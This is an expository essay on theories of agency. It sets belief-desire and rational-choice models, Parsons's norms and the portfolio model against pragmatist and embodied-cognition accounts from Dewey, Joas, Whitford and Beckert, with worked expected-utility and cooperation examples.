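# Embodied cognition and pragmatism against the belief-desire model of agency

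## Two standard models of action and the mental states they assume

In the belief-desire model of agency, people act because of what they want and what they believe. A woman crosses the road because she wants bread and believes that the shop opposite sells it. Most everyday explanations of behaviour have this form, and so do many in economics, sociology and philosophy. In rational-choice theories, which economists built on this model, agents choose the option that best serves their preferences, given their beliefs. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons kept the model's outline and added shared social norms, which he thought fix people's ends and limit their means. Two groups of critics object to what these two accounts share. Pragmatist philosophers, and sociologists who follow them, hold that goals take shape while people act. Researchers on embodied cognition hold that skilled bodies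 produce much of the behaviour that the model attributes to beliefs and desires in the head. The dispute also bears on machines, since people now ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems that have no bodies.

### Intentional states

Beliefs and desires are mental states that are about something, as are a fear of dogs and a memory of a funeral. Philosophers call this property intentionality. It is easily confused with intention in the ordinary sense of a plan to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that intentions are one specific kind of mental state, with a special role in bringing about action, while intentionality is a feature they share with beliefs, hopes, love and hatred. An intention to visit Rome has intentionality because it is about visiting Rome. The belief that Rome is hot in August has it too, though a person can hold that belief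 without intending to do anything.

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that all mental states have it and nothing physical does. He also noticed that mental states can be directed at things that don't exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, although nobody can kiss a person who doesn't exist. Explanations of action often rely on this feature of mental states. If a man runs for a train that the railway cancelled an hour ago, his belief about the train explains his running even though there is no train.

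A state of this kind is about the world, and its content determines what the world must be like for the state to be true or accurate. Many philosophers explain content by supposing that people have mental representations, inner states that stand for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Two states can be about the same object but differ in content, and that difference can affect what a person does. In a standard example, Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she does not know that both names refer to the same planet. If someone asks her to point at Phosphorus, she will not point. To explain her behavior, we need to know how she thinks of the planet as well as which planet it is.

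Beliefs and desires differ in how their contents relate to the world. In *Belief and Desire*, the philosopher Björn Petersson compares beliefs to maps. A map that does not match the terrain is wrong and should be corrected, whereas a desire that does not match the world is merely unsatisfied, and the person who has it may try to change the world instead. On this view, desires set the goal and beliefs only help the agent reach it. Critics of the model deny that the goal comes before the action.

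### Rational choice

Rational-choice theorists turn beliefs and desires into a procedure for choosing an action. In *A Primer on Decision Making*, the organisation theorist James March (1994) reduced it to four questions, one for each element of a rational choice: alternatives (what actions are possible?), beliefs (what consequences might follow from each action, and how likely are they?), preferences (how much does the decision maker value those consequences?) and a decision rule (how should she choose among the alternatives, given those values?).

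March's fourth question has more than one possible answer. A cautious person might pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The usual rule in economics is to maximise subjective expected utility:

$$SEU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an action and $s$ runs over the ways the world might turn out, which decision theorists call states. The probability $p(s)$ measures how likely the agent thinks each state is. The utility $u(a,s)$ measures how much she values the outcome of doing $a$ in state $s$. For each action, the utilities are multiplied by the probabilities of their states and added up, and the agent should choose the action with the largest total. The theory is "subjective" because the probabilities and utilities are the agent's own.

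Suppose a woman on her way to dinner can walk or take a cab. She enjoys walking when it is dry and hates it when it is wet.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 0 |
| Cab | 6 | 6 |

If $r$ is her probability of rain, walking has an expected utility of $10(1-r) + 0r$, or $10 - 10r$. The cab is worth 6 whatever the weather. Walking is better when $10 - 10r$ exceeds 6, that is, when the chance of rain is below 40%. She should therefore walk at 30%, where walking is worth 7, and take the cab at 50%, where walking is worth 5. If she walks at 30% and gets soaked, the theorist will call her unlucky but not irrational.

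The point at which she switches depends only on where the cab's utility lies between those of the wet walk and the dry one, which here is six-tenths of the way up. Doubling every utility in the table and adding 3 makes a dry walk worth 23, a wet one 3 and the cab 15, but she still switches at exactly 40%.

One can also work backwards from her choices to her utilities. Suppose an observer knows nothing about her tastes but sees that she walks when the forecast chance of rain is under 40% and takes a cab when it is higher. Suppose also that she believes the forecasts. The scale is arbitrary, so the observer can set the wet walk at 0 and the dry walk at 10. The cab must then be worth 6, which is the expected utility of walking when the chance of rain is 40%.

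### What the theorems prove

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern generalized this backward step in 1944. They considered a person who chooses among lotteries with known probabilities and whose preferences obey a few axioms. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). The other axioms rule out infinitely large differences in value and require that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse her preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

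In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage went further by doing without the known probabilities. He started from preferences among acts whose results depend on uncertain events. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, treats rain as more likely than not. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, we can derive from them a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

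The theorems show that an agent whose choices are sufficiently consistent can be described as evaluating acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility" (encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*). They do not show that she calculates anything, or that anything in her head corresponds to the 6 in the table. They also leave open whether real people satisfy the axioms. Viale and Gallagher (2026), in *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, stress that von Neumann and Morgenstern never meant their axioms to describe what people do or to tell them what to do. Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which the agent knows every possible state and every consequence in advance.

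Others soon put the mathematics to both of those further uses. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguish a descriptive interpretation, on which agents really have degrees of belief and maximise expected utility, from a normative one, on which they ought to. Viale and Gallagher trace how laboratory psychology combined the two. From the 1950s the psychologist Ward Edwards tested people on bets and lotteries, using expected utility as the standard and treating departures from it as failures of rationality. Psychologists also came to match each part of the formula, which had been a way of describing consistent choices, to a mental process: perception and memory supply information, and the mind represents the possible states of the world, evaluates them, and computes what to do.

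### Parsons and the place of norms

Parsons thought that a theory of society could not start by taking preferences as given, as economists usually do. In *The Unit Act of Action Systems*, a passage from *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he divided action into units, much as physicists divide a mechanical system into particles. Every "unit act" has an actor and an end, a future state of affairs that will not come about, or will not last, unless the actor does something. The act takes place in a situation, which contains conditions that the actor cannot alter and means that she can control. It also has a normative orientation, some standard by which she selects among the available means.

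Parsons required such a standard but did not insist on a particular one, as long as the actor's choice of means was neither random nor a mere effect of the conditions. The walker's end is to arrive at dinner, the distance and the weather are conditions, and taking a cab and walking are means. She may choose between them by efficiency, as the economist supposes, but she may also follow the rule that guests should not arrive wet, or walk because her friends frown on people who take a cab for half a mile. In Parsons's scheme, efficiency is one norm among others, and the economist's rational actor is a special case.

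Parsons analysed each situation as it appears to the actor, who can therefore be wrong about her means and fail to reach her end. He also insisted that the actor is a self and not an organism, and that her body is as much a part of her situation as the external environment is. A sore knee is part of her situation in the same way as a rainstorm. Parsons separates the agent from the body more openly than most of the standard literature does, and embodied-cognition researchers reject this separation.

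Parsons directed his best-known argument, the "utilitarian dilemma", at the economists' version of the unit act. Anthony King (2009), in *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, warns that the name is misleading because Parsons meant individualism in general, and above all the rational actor of economics, whose ends bear no systematic relation to anyone else's. Parsons was not engaging closely with Bentham or Mill.

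If people choose their own ends, a theorist who considers only separate individuals has no reason to expect different people's ends to fit together, and has to treat them as random. If the ends are not random, something must determine them, and an individualist theory leaves only heredity and environment. Those are conditions of action, so people then don't choose their ends at all. Parsons found this dilemma in its purest form in Thomas Hobbes, whose free individuals fall into a war of all against all and escape it only by submitting to an absolute sovereign. The sovereign restores order by taking away the independence that Hobbes first assumed. Parsons's own solution was that people share values, which allows their ends to be their own and still fit together.

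King reads the dilemma as showing that independent, rational individuals could never cooperate, which seems too strong. A baker who wants money and a customer who wants bread have different ends, and that difference makes the exchange worthwhile for both. The individualist still has to explain why the customer pays instead of grabbing the loaf, and why both regard it as the baker's to sell. An economist can try to answer by citing the threat of punishment or the value of a good reputation. Parsons doubted that such calculations could hold a society together by themselves, and one can share his doubt without accepting that ends must be either common or chaotic.

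### The portfolio model

Parsons criticised the economists' model but kept much of it. Beckert (1999), in *Economic Action and Embeddedness*, describes the result as a division of labour in which economists study how people allocate means to given ends and sociologists study where the ultimate values come from. Both still divide action into an actor, an end, means and conditions, and treat these as ideally independent of one another. The actor has an end before looking for means, and the means do not change it. An outsider who knew the actor's preferences and constraints could in principle predict what she would do.

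Beckert finds the same structure in Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which many people consider a clean break from rational choice. Simon pointed out that human minds cannot compare every option, so people stop searching when they find one that meets their level of aspiration. But the search still serves an end the person had before it began. On Beckert's reading, a mind with enough computing power would optimise instead.

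In *Choice, Rationality and Social Theory* (1988), the British social theorist Barry Hindess examined the general underlying assumption, known as the portfolio model. In this model, an actor carries a fairly stable set of beliefs and desires from situation to situation and acts from it, much as an investor holds a portfolio of shares. Rational-choice theorists add that desires have a utilitarian structure, so the actor can weigh any of them against any other, and that rational action is the standard case by which to understand all other action. Hindess argued that nothing in the portfolio model justifies either addition. One can therefore drop both and keep the portfolio, which is roughly what Parsons did when he gave his actor norms and values instead of the economist's utility function.

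The model depends on stability. If the walker's tastes on Monday are no guide to her tastes on Friday, then Monday's choices predict nothing, and citing her preferences on Friday only repeats what she did that day. The model can allow the contents of the portfolio to change as people learn things and grow tired of things, but not to depend so heavily on each new situation that nothing carries over.

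Hindess objected that explanations from a portfolio obscure the techniques, procedures and forms of thought that people use to reach decisions. Two managers with the same beliefs and desires may decide differently because one works from a cash-flow forecast and the other from last year's budget. He also doubted that the model was as obvious as its defenders supposed when applied to animals or companies rather than individual people. Among other cases, he discussed a Marxist argument about competition. If the market drives out every firm that fails to maximise profit, the survivors will look like profit maximisers whatever their managers want, so the pattern of maximising could exist without any portfolio that produces it.

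### Three readings of "belief" and "preference"

The example of the firms raises the question of what people claim when they attribute beliefs and preferences to anything. Suppose the woman in the rain example takes the cab, and a friend says, "She thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Philosophers and economists have understood such remarks in at least three ways.

On the inner-cause reading, which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended from the 1970s on, the friend is describing states in the head that cause the action. To believe that it will rain is to have a mental representation with that content that functions as a belief. To want to stay dry is to have another representation that functions as a desire. Fodor thought that these representations have parts and a grammar, like sentences, and that mental processes respond to their form much as a computer responds to the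 form of its symbols. The belief and the desire together cause her arm to go up when a cab comes past. This is a bold claim about what happens inside people, and scientists could find it to be false.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett interpreted beliefs as patterns in behaviour. He began with how people predict what a system will do. They can use its physics or its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. They can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this when they play against a chess computer, because they could never trace its circuits in time. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that if this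 strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across a wide range of cases, then the system has the beliefs in question. It need not have an inner sentence matching each belief. Dennett did not think this made beliefs fictions, because the patterns in behaviour exist and an observer who refuses to take the intentional stance will miss them.

Many economists claim less about the mind than either philosopher. On the as-if reading, utilities and probabilities summarise a pattern of choices and describe nothing in the mind. This is the usual understanding of "revealed preference", an approach that Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Saying that the woman prefers the cab when rain is likely means only that she takes it then, when she could have walked. As-if theorists like to point out how little psychology a model needs. *Preferences* (Freese 2008) uses the example of a famous model by Thomas Schelling,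 in which racially segregated neighbourhoods emerge because residents move away when too many of their neighbours are unlike them. A researcher can write this as a rule, such as "move if more than two-thirds of the neighbours are different", without saying what the residents want.

The modesty has a drawback. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes economists who equate being rational with making consistent choices, and observes that choices are consistent only relative to some theory that predicts them. Every theory of choice posits some pattern, so if being rational only means fitting a pattern, "rational-choice theory" is a tautology.

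Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against the as-if reading. They call it behaviourism, the view that talk of preferences and beliefs merely redescribes behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that these terms pick out real features of people, as "electron" picks out something real in physics. In their example, Franz went to Starbucks because he wanted coffee and believed that there was some there and none in his office. A decision theorist who writes down an ordering of outcomes and a probability function is giving the same explanation in a more exact form.

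Dietrich and List distinguish two claims that are often both called revealed preference. The epistemological claim is that choices are the only evidence economists may use, and the ontological claim is that economic theories are only about choices. One can accept the first and reject the second, because theories routinely go beyond their evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no good reason to limit the evidence to choices, since sciences keep finding new ways to observe things.

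An example borrowed from Amartya Sen shows why the difference matters. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since the guest prefers medium to small in the first case and reverses this in the second, yet nobody would call the guest irrational. The guest may care about what else is on the plate and prefer not to take the biggest apple there, may be obeying a norm of politeness, or may be trying to win the host's good opinion. These hypotheses imply the same two choices, but they differ in what the guest would say if asked, and may differ in what the guest would do when the host is out of the room. If economic theories were only about choices, there would be no fact about which hypothesis was right. Economists and followers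 of Parsons would also have nothing to disagree about here, since each camp could redescribe the other's explanation in its own terms, as a preference or as a norm.

The general argument behind the example is that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. The best theories of economic decision making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs. Economics is a normal science, and in any normal science researchers provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories cannot do without, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.

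The argument is valid, but its force depends on the clause about independent reasons. Dietrich and List suspect that few economists would want to base their case on doubts about economic theory itself. Pragmatists and embodied-cognition researchers are willing to, because they think theories built from preferences and beliefs get action wrong, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. It works best against an economist who uses such theories every day but doesn't believe that the preferences and beliefs they describe exist.

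The conclusion is also weaker than Fodor's view. Dietrich and List provisionally count anything that plays the motivating role of a preference as a preference, whatever it consists of. They do not require sentence-like representations, and they oppose those neuroeconomists who would replace talk of mental states with talk of brain processes. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, replies that a mentalism that identifies mental states by their role is hard to distinguish from behaviourism. He argues that hypotheses about such roles amount to hypotheses about which inputs dispose a person to which outputs, and a behaviourist can accept those. If Clarke is right, mentalists must either say more about the inner workings, which moves them towards Fodor, or admit that little separates them from behaviourists.

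Anyone who argues against beliefs and desires therefore has to say which reading is the target. If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain like a sentence about rain, that would count against Fodor's reading but not Dennett's. If the walker's choices followed no regular pattern, no utility function would fit them, and both the as-if reading and Dennett's would fail for her. Evidence that her goals shift while she is walking counts against a stable portfolio. An economist who only summarises finished choices might consider that evidence irrelevant, though it is disputed whether a theory limited to such summaries is worth having.

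### Pragmatism and embodied cognition

Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey founded in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Peirce proposed clarifying an idea by asking what practical difference it would make. The pragmatists regarded thinking as part of how living creatures deal with their surroundings, chiefly when their habits fail. By a habit they meant an acquired and adaptable disposition to act, not a mindless routine. Dewey, and later sociologists such as Hans Joas and Beckert, concluded that people work out their ends and means together as they act.

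Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body beyond the brain. Viale and Gallagher, who defend a version of it, aim to explain the whole system of brain, body and environment, and they count moving around to get a better look as part of solving a problem. Moderate versions keep mental representations, and so can accept much of Fodor's picture, but they hold that the body shapes these representations. A person's idea of a steep hill, for example, may depend partly on the legs they would climb it with. Radical versions, such as Anthony Chemero's in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), have to reject Fodor's picture entirely, because they do away with mental representations and explain skilled behaviour by an animal's continuous interaction with its surroundings.

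## How goals take shape during action

### The child and the candle

In the 1890s many psychologists explained behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus excites a sense organ, the excitation passes through the nervous system, and a muscle responds. In William James's example, the light of a candle makes a small child reach for it, and the burn makes the child pull back. Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), accepted this account as a rough practical description but not as good psychology, because it divides one continuous activity into pieces and leaves psychologists to explain how they fit together.

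Dewey pointed out that a child's reach for a candle starts with looking, which already involves movement. The child turns the head and focuses the eyes, and those movements help determine what the child sees. The child keeps looking throughout the reach, since the arm goes astray if the eyes wander from the candle. After the burn, the child sees the candle as a light that hurts. Because seeing guides the reach and the outcome of the reach changes what the child sees, Dewey preferred to call the process a circuit.

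His second example was a sudden loud noise. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had analysed it as a sound, then attention to the sound, then flight. Dewey objected that this leaves out what the person was doing beforehand. Someone who is reading, hunting, carrying out a chemical experiment or keeping watch alone in the dark hears something different in each case, because the noise interrupts a different activity. A person who runs away keeps hearing the noise while running, because the purpose of running is to get away from it.

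On this account, "stimulus" and "response" name the roles events play within an activity, and the difference between them matters to the person only when the activity stalls. Dewey imagined a child who hesitates to reach for a light because bright things have sometimes been toys, sometimes food and sometimes painful. "Should I reach?" and "What sort of light is this?" are then the same question. George Herbert Mead, another early pragmatist, retold the case in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines* (1900) as a clash between tendencies to act, in which the child notices the sensation of light as a problem to solve.

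Dewey also described the "psychological fallacy," in which an observer reads a feature of a finished process back into the events that led up to it. Once the child has learned about candles, an observer can separate the stimulus from the response, and so assumes that they were separate all along. Beckert similarly criticizes revealed preference as a way of declaring choices rational after the fact. If a woman takes a cab, the observer concludes that she preferred the cab before she took it, though she may have formed the preference while standing at the kerb.

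Dewey's 1896 paper contains no experiment, and its main example does not show that goals change. A thermostat also works in a circuit, alternately measuring and heating, while its target temperature stays where the owner set it. Even the hesitating child can fit the belief-desire model, since the child wants pleasure, wants to avoid pain, and doesn't yet know which this light will bring. Dewey needed an account of goals as well as stimuli to reach the conclusion that the model's critics draw.

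### Ends-in-view

Dewey suggested in the 1920s that people first threw things without aiming at anything. They liked some of the results and disliked others, began to throw with those results in mind, and eventually set up targets, which made the throwing more accurate and more interesting. He concluded that a goal is a device for guiding what someone is doing now, and he called such a goal an end-in-view. A sailor steers by the stars in this way without hoping to reach them. The harbour is a goal in a fuller sense, but for the sailor it is mainly the place where the activity will have to change direction. The voyage ends there and a stay in port begins.

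For Dewey, an end-in-view is the particular foreseen result that helps a person decide what to do next. His account allows that people have purposes and that results they don't think about can be important. A man absorbed in his work seldom reflects that it feeds his family, although that may be its most important result.

Desires have a similar origin in Dewey's account. While habits run smoothly, people have little reason to form wishes about what they are doing. Someone who comes home and unlocks the door every evening doesn't desire a key until they find their pocket empty. In his later work on valuation, Dewey added that the best measure of how much people value an end is the care they take over the means to it, and that what they say about its worth is a poor guide. This resembles revealed preference, except that Dewey would infer little from a single choice. He was interested in how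 much trouble a person goes to over time, and whether they still pursue the end once they know what it requires them to do or give up.

If ends can be revised, we need a way to tell a sensible revision from a whim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey's test is to live by a value judgment and see whether the results are more satisfactory than those of the alternatives. A lawyer who thinks a partnership is worth any sacrifice can see what living by that judgment does to her evenings and friendships, and may reconsider. If she refuses to re-examine her end, she will overlook these results. Dewey compared this to holding a finger close to one eye and concluding that the finger is larger than the distant mountain it covers.

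### Deliberation as rehearsal

Dewey held that deliberation begins when habits and impulses conflict and block one another. The person then tries out each course of action in imagination, a process he called dramatic rehearsal. This has a great advantage, since an imagined act can be taken back. As she pictures where a course of action would lead, she feels pleased, bored or alarmed. These feelings are present reactions to the imagined scene, not estimates of how she will feel later. She has chosen when she finds a course she can picture without running into further trouble.

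Dewey thought that people who are deliberating have too many preferences rather than too few, because they want several things that they cannot have together. Deliberation ends in a unified preference, which may differ from all those they began with. Rational-choice theorists hold that people decide by consulting a ranking of their preferences, whereas Dewey thought that people produce the ranking by deciding. He considered a choice unreasonable when one vivid object crowds out everything else, and reasonable when it takes account of all the competing tendencies and, where necessary, remakes old aims.

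Dewey set this account against the utilitarian idea that people add up future pleasures and pains. He argued that nobody can do this because future pleasure depends on a person's circumstances and state of mind at the time. A meal that someone pictures while hungry may arrive when she is full. The objection is stronger against Jeremy Bentham than against modern economists, whose utilities need not measure pleasure and whose agents can assign probabilities to being hungry or full.

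Another argument is harder to accommodate within the modern theory. Someone choosing between becoming a merchant and becoming a schoolteacher is also choosing what sort of person to be. Each career would give her different habits of thought and feeling, and so a different standpoint from which to judge the results. She could rank the careers by her present tastes, but she is also deciding whether to keep those tastes. Dewey contrasted her with an investor comparing a bond with a stock. The investor has already settled what kind of activity to engage in and has only quantities left to compare, so calculation is the right method for that choice.

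### Whitford's argument against the portfolio

In 2002 the American sociologist Josh Whitford turned Dewey's account of ends into a case against rational-choice theory. His target was the portfolio model, and one can set out his argument in steps:

1. Means and ends are distinct only in analysis. In an actual course of action the same thing can be both, as the harbour is for the sailor.
2. People discover new means while they act, and new means reveal ends that they had not considered.
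3. So nobody has a complete ordering, before acting, of everything she may come to want.
4. Rational-choice theory assumes such an ordering in its completeness axiom.

Whitford thought that the best-known critics of rational choice still assumed that people bring a portfolio of beliefs and desires to the action. Parsons's shared norms change what is in the portfolio, and Simon's bounded rationality changes how well people use it.

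The earlier example of the woman on her way to dinner shows the difference. In the economist's version, she weighs the walk against the cab before leaving. Retold in Whitford's way, she sets out on foot because she usually does. She is no more trying to stay dry than she is trying to keep her shoes on, until rain interrupts her and staying dry becomes a goal. She shelters in a bookshop and finds a book her host would love, so now she wants to bring a present. Another guest turns up with a large umbrella. They walk the rest of the way together, deep in conversation, and arrive late and fairly damp.

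If someone had asked her at home, she would have chosen to arrive dry and on time rather than damp and late. By the end of the evening, she would not trade her late, damp arrival for the alternative. An observer who had inferred her utilities from earlier choices would have a value for a wet walk, but for a different kind of wet walk from the one she took.

A defender of the portfolio model will say that the woman in the story always liked company and giving presents, and only learned on the way that both were available. This reply is difficult to refute, partly because someone can always find an older, more general desire that covers a new goal. Whitford could answer that this is another case of the psychological fallacy Dewey described. His answer would be stronger with evidence that the general desire was not there, which the story of one evening cannot provide.

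The first premise also supports the argument less than its position suggests. Something can be both a means and an end even if a person knows in advance exactly how much she values it in each role. A keen cyclist who rides to work, for example, may have a settled view of how much she values the ride and how much she values arriving. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is a claim about how often people make certain discoveries. Rational-choice theory also does not require a person to rank everything she might ever want. Savage meant his version only for small worlds, where the agent has nothing of this kind left to discover. Whitford's argument does challenge the idea that social scientists should turn to rational-choice theory first, whatever they are studying. If small worlds are uncommon, it is a good theory of some choices but a doubtful starting point for studying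 the rest.

### Joas on purpose and the social self

The German sociologist Hans Joas drew a broader theory from the same pragmatist writings in *The Creativity of Action* (1996). He identified three assumptions that rational-choice and norm-based theories share, which Colapietro (2009) quotes and discusses in *A Revised Portrait of Human Agency*: the actor is capable of purposive action, controls her own body, and is autonomous in relation to other people and her surroundings. Joas did not deny that people are often like this, but he objected to treating it as the normal case, because theorists then class habit, play, ritual and improvisation as "non-rational" action and see no need to explain them properly.

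Joas opposed the first assumption with what he called a non-teleological interpretation of the intentionality of action. "Intentionality" here means the purposive character of action, which is narrower than the aboutness that philosophers usually have in mind. A teleological interpretation explains an act by the goal it aims at. Joas's idea, as Beckert reports it, is that people enter a situation with half-formed expectations and tendencies from past experience, and usually just carry on. They form clear, explicit goals when carrying on fails. On this view, a situation is more than a place to pursue a goal. People speak of getting into situations, which concern or challenge them before they have decided anything. Joas borrowed the philosopher Dietrich Böhler's term "quasi-dialogue" for the exchange that follows, in which the person does something, sees what happens, and understands both the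 problem and her own aim a little better.

"Non-teleological" is a misleading name for Joas's account of action. Colapietro, who is sympathetic to Joas, points out that James described every consciousness as a fighter for ends, and that Peirce spoke of a "developmental teleology" in which purposes evolve instead of being fixed from the start. Joas also kept Dewey's ends-in-view, but he rejected ends that are settled before the action and independent of it. His argument therefore depends largely on how many ends are really like that and how specific they have to be.

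Joas answered the second assumption by calling for an account of the body as more than an instrument of action, and the third by turning to Mead's theory of the self. Mead held that people become able to think about themselves by taking up others' attitudes towards them. A child first does this with particular people, and later with the "generalised other", Mead's term for the expectations of a whole group. Mead distinguished the "me", the attitudes a person has absorbed, from the "I", her response to them, which is not fixed in advance and can surprise even her.

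Rational-choice theorists also suppose that people anticipate others' reactions, but they treat these as facts an agent considers in pursuing her own aims. Beckert takes from Mead the stronger idea that people find out what to want partly by seeing the situation as others would. When the walker pictures her host opening the door to a dripping guest, she sees a disadvantage of getting wet, and the picture also helps make staying dry matter to her. Parsons also held that goals have a social origin, but in Mead's account the "I" can respond to the group's expectations in several ways.

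The social origin of the self is not enough to support Joas's objection to the standard models. Someone may owe all her tastes to her upbringing and still have settled tastes by Friday evening, which is all that the portfolio model requires. The objection succeeds only if other people's expectations continue to shape her goals while she acts, as they do when the walker thinks of her host.

### Innovation

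Beckert chose innovation as a test case because its goal seems to be missing at the outset. To pick the best means to an innovation, an inventor would have to know what the innovation is, but anyone who knew that would have no need to innovate. Beckert concludes that a firm cannot calculate the best amount to spend on research when it does not know what the research will produce, and that nobody can describe the inventor's work as a choice among means to an end that already existed.

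In this strong form, the paradox resembles one in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. The usual answer also applies here. A chemist can look for a compound that kills the malaria parasite without knowing which compound will do it. Her goal is definite, but she lacks the means. A firm's directors can also budget for research without foreseeing the results, if they know roughly how often earlier projects paid off and how well. Some innovations, then, are ordinary problems of choice under uncertainty.

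Beckert's case is stronger for problems in which people don't know at the start what would count as a solution. An architect's client, for example, wants a house that feels open but also private, and can't say how much of either until there are sketches to look at. Beckert cites two observers of designers at work. Donald Schön concluded that designers work out means and ends together as they frame the problem, and Eckersley (1988) found that interior designers set themselves goals throughout the work, not only in its early stages. In textbook models of design, by contrast, the designer defines the ends first, then plans, builds and installs a system. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina found that scientists often define their research problem once they have a solution in sight.

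Other studies that Beckert cites help explain why the textbook picture survives. Davies and Castell (1992) report that designers often describe their work as systematic when it was not. Hollis and Nell (1975) similarly observe that large corporations rarely expand or merge to achieve clearly defined ends, and define the ends afterwards. If that is right, economists who rely on such records will find more advance planning than there was, and people's accounts of their own goals are weaker evidence for everyone, including pragmatists.

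These findings are good evidence against the idea that designers start with a full list of goals, but they are less decisive about preferences. An interior designer who decides halfway through to hide the radiators has a new goal, but it may be what economists would call a subgoal, serving an old goal such as pleasing the client. A firm's managers may similarly have wanted profit all along, whatever product they ended up making. Pragmatists answer that an aim as general as profit gives a designer almost no guidance, because she cannot use it to decide whether to work on the radiators or the lighting. In their view, the goals that guide her are those she arrives at as she works. Beckert also cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought entrepreneurs were driven less by money than by the will to win, the wish to found a private empire and the joy of creating things.

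Beckert applies Dewey's account of interrupted habit to firms. A company makes a product in its usual way until sales fall, and then its managers have to ask what they are trying to sell and to whom. Some managers deliberately disrupt their own routines before sales fall, by comparing their methods with those of competitors or by putting people from different backgrounds on one team.

### Cooperation

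Cooperation is a harder test for the pragmatists, because economists already have an exact theory of it. Suppose two firms deal with each other repeatedly. In each round both earn $R$ if they cooperate and $P$ if they cheat each other, and a firm that cheats a cooperative partner earns $T$, where $T$ is larger than $R$ and $R$ is larger than $P$. Each firm cooperates until the other cheats and never again afterwards. If $\delta$ is the weight that a firm gives to the next round's earnings compared with this round's, then cooperation pays when

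$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$ the threshold is one half. A firm that values next year's earnings at 60% of this year's should cooperate, and one that values them at 40% should cheat.

The calculation needs information that real partners often lack. For example, Beckert says each side must have an idea of how long the dealings will last, be able to see whether the other has cheated, and know what it would gain by paying for more supervision. He concludes that cooperation depends on trust, by which he means an expectation, without a guarantee or calculated probability, that the other side won't exploit a first friendly move. People maintain this trust by showing one another that they can rely on it, as cabin crew do by looking relaxed before take-off.

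Whitford extended this argument using the work of the American social scientist Charles Sabel, who studied firms that develop products together in an arrangement he called "learning by monitoring". The firms start from a provisional design, continually compare it with alternatives, and change their targets in light of what they find. For example, a carmaker might ask a supplier for a cheaper brake. The supplier's engineers find that a different housing would cost the same but weigh much less, and the carmaker's engineers, who had not been thinking about weight, realise that a lighter brake would let them redesign the wheel. Both firms now want something that neither wanted when they signed the contract. By exchanging drawings and cost figures, each has also learned a good deal about whether the other is doing its share.

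These firms could not have assigned values to the payoffs $T$, $R$ and $P$ at the outset, because they had not yet worked out what they were going to produce. Whitford uses Sabel's research to show that partners can define their interests by cooperating, so a theory that starts from those interests leaves out how they formed. Still, the carmaker had a reason to enter the partnership and expected to earn something from it. The economist's model can explain why the two firms began talking and why neither walked away in the first month, but Sabel's account better explains what they later came to want.

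### An updated portfolio

Defenders of rational choice can accept most of these examples. Agents in their models are allowed to learn. Suppose that the walker, if it starts to rain, can still hail a cab on the way and arrive only slightly wet, an outcome worth 5 to her. Setting out on foot is now worth 10 if it stays dry and 5 if it rains, which gives an expected utility of

$$10(1-r) + 5r = 10 - 5r$$

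where $r$ is the probability of rain. Taking a cab from the door is still worth 6, so she should start walking as long as the chance of rain is below 80%. Before, when she had to commit herself, the limit was 40%. The difference is the value of keeping her options open, and an observer who saw her set out under black clouds and change her mind at the corner might wrongly conclude that she had no plan.

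The same approach also works for tastes. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed that if a person likes to keep her options open, and her choices among sets of options meet certain conditions, she behaves as if she were preparing for several tastes she might have later. Other economists model tastes that change with experience in a regular way, so that someone who listens to more opera comes to enjoy it more.

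Beckert anticipated this sort of reply, noting that a theory in which preferences occasionally shift still treats fixed preferences as the normal state. Kreps's agent must also have a list of the options she may later choose from. The walker who stepped into the bookshop had no such list, or at least none that included sharing an umbrella.

Peter Abell, a British sociologist, defended rational choice more modestly, as a benchmark. He argued that social scientists should begin by assuming that people choose rationally, and bring in other explanations only where that assumption fails. One attraction of this policy is that researchers can see when they have something to explain. A drawback is that the benchmark affects what looks like a failure. The walker who arrives late with a book under her arm has been inconsistent if she is judged against fixed preferences, but she has done rather well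 by Dewey's account of deliberation.

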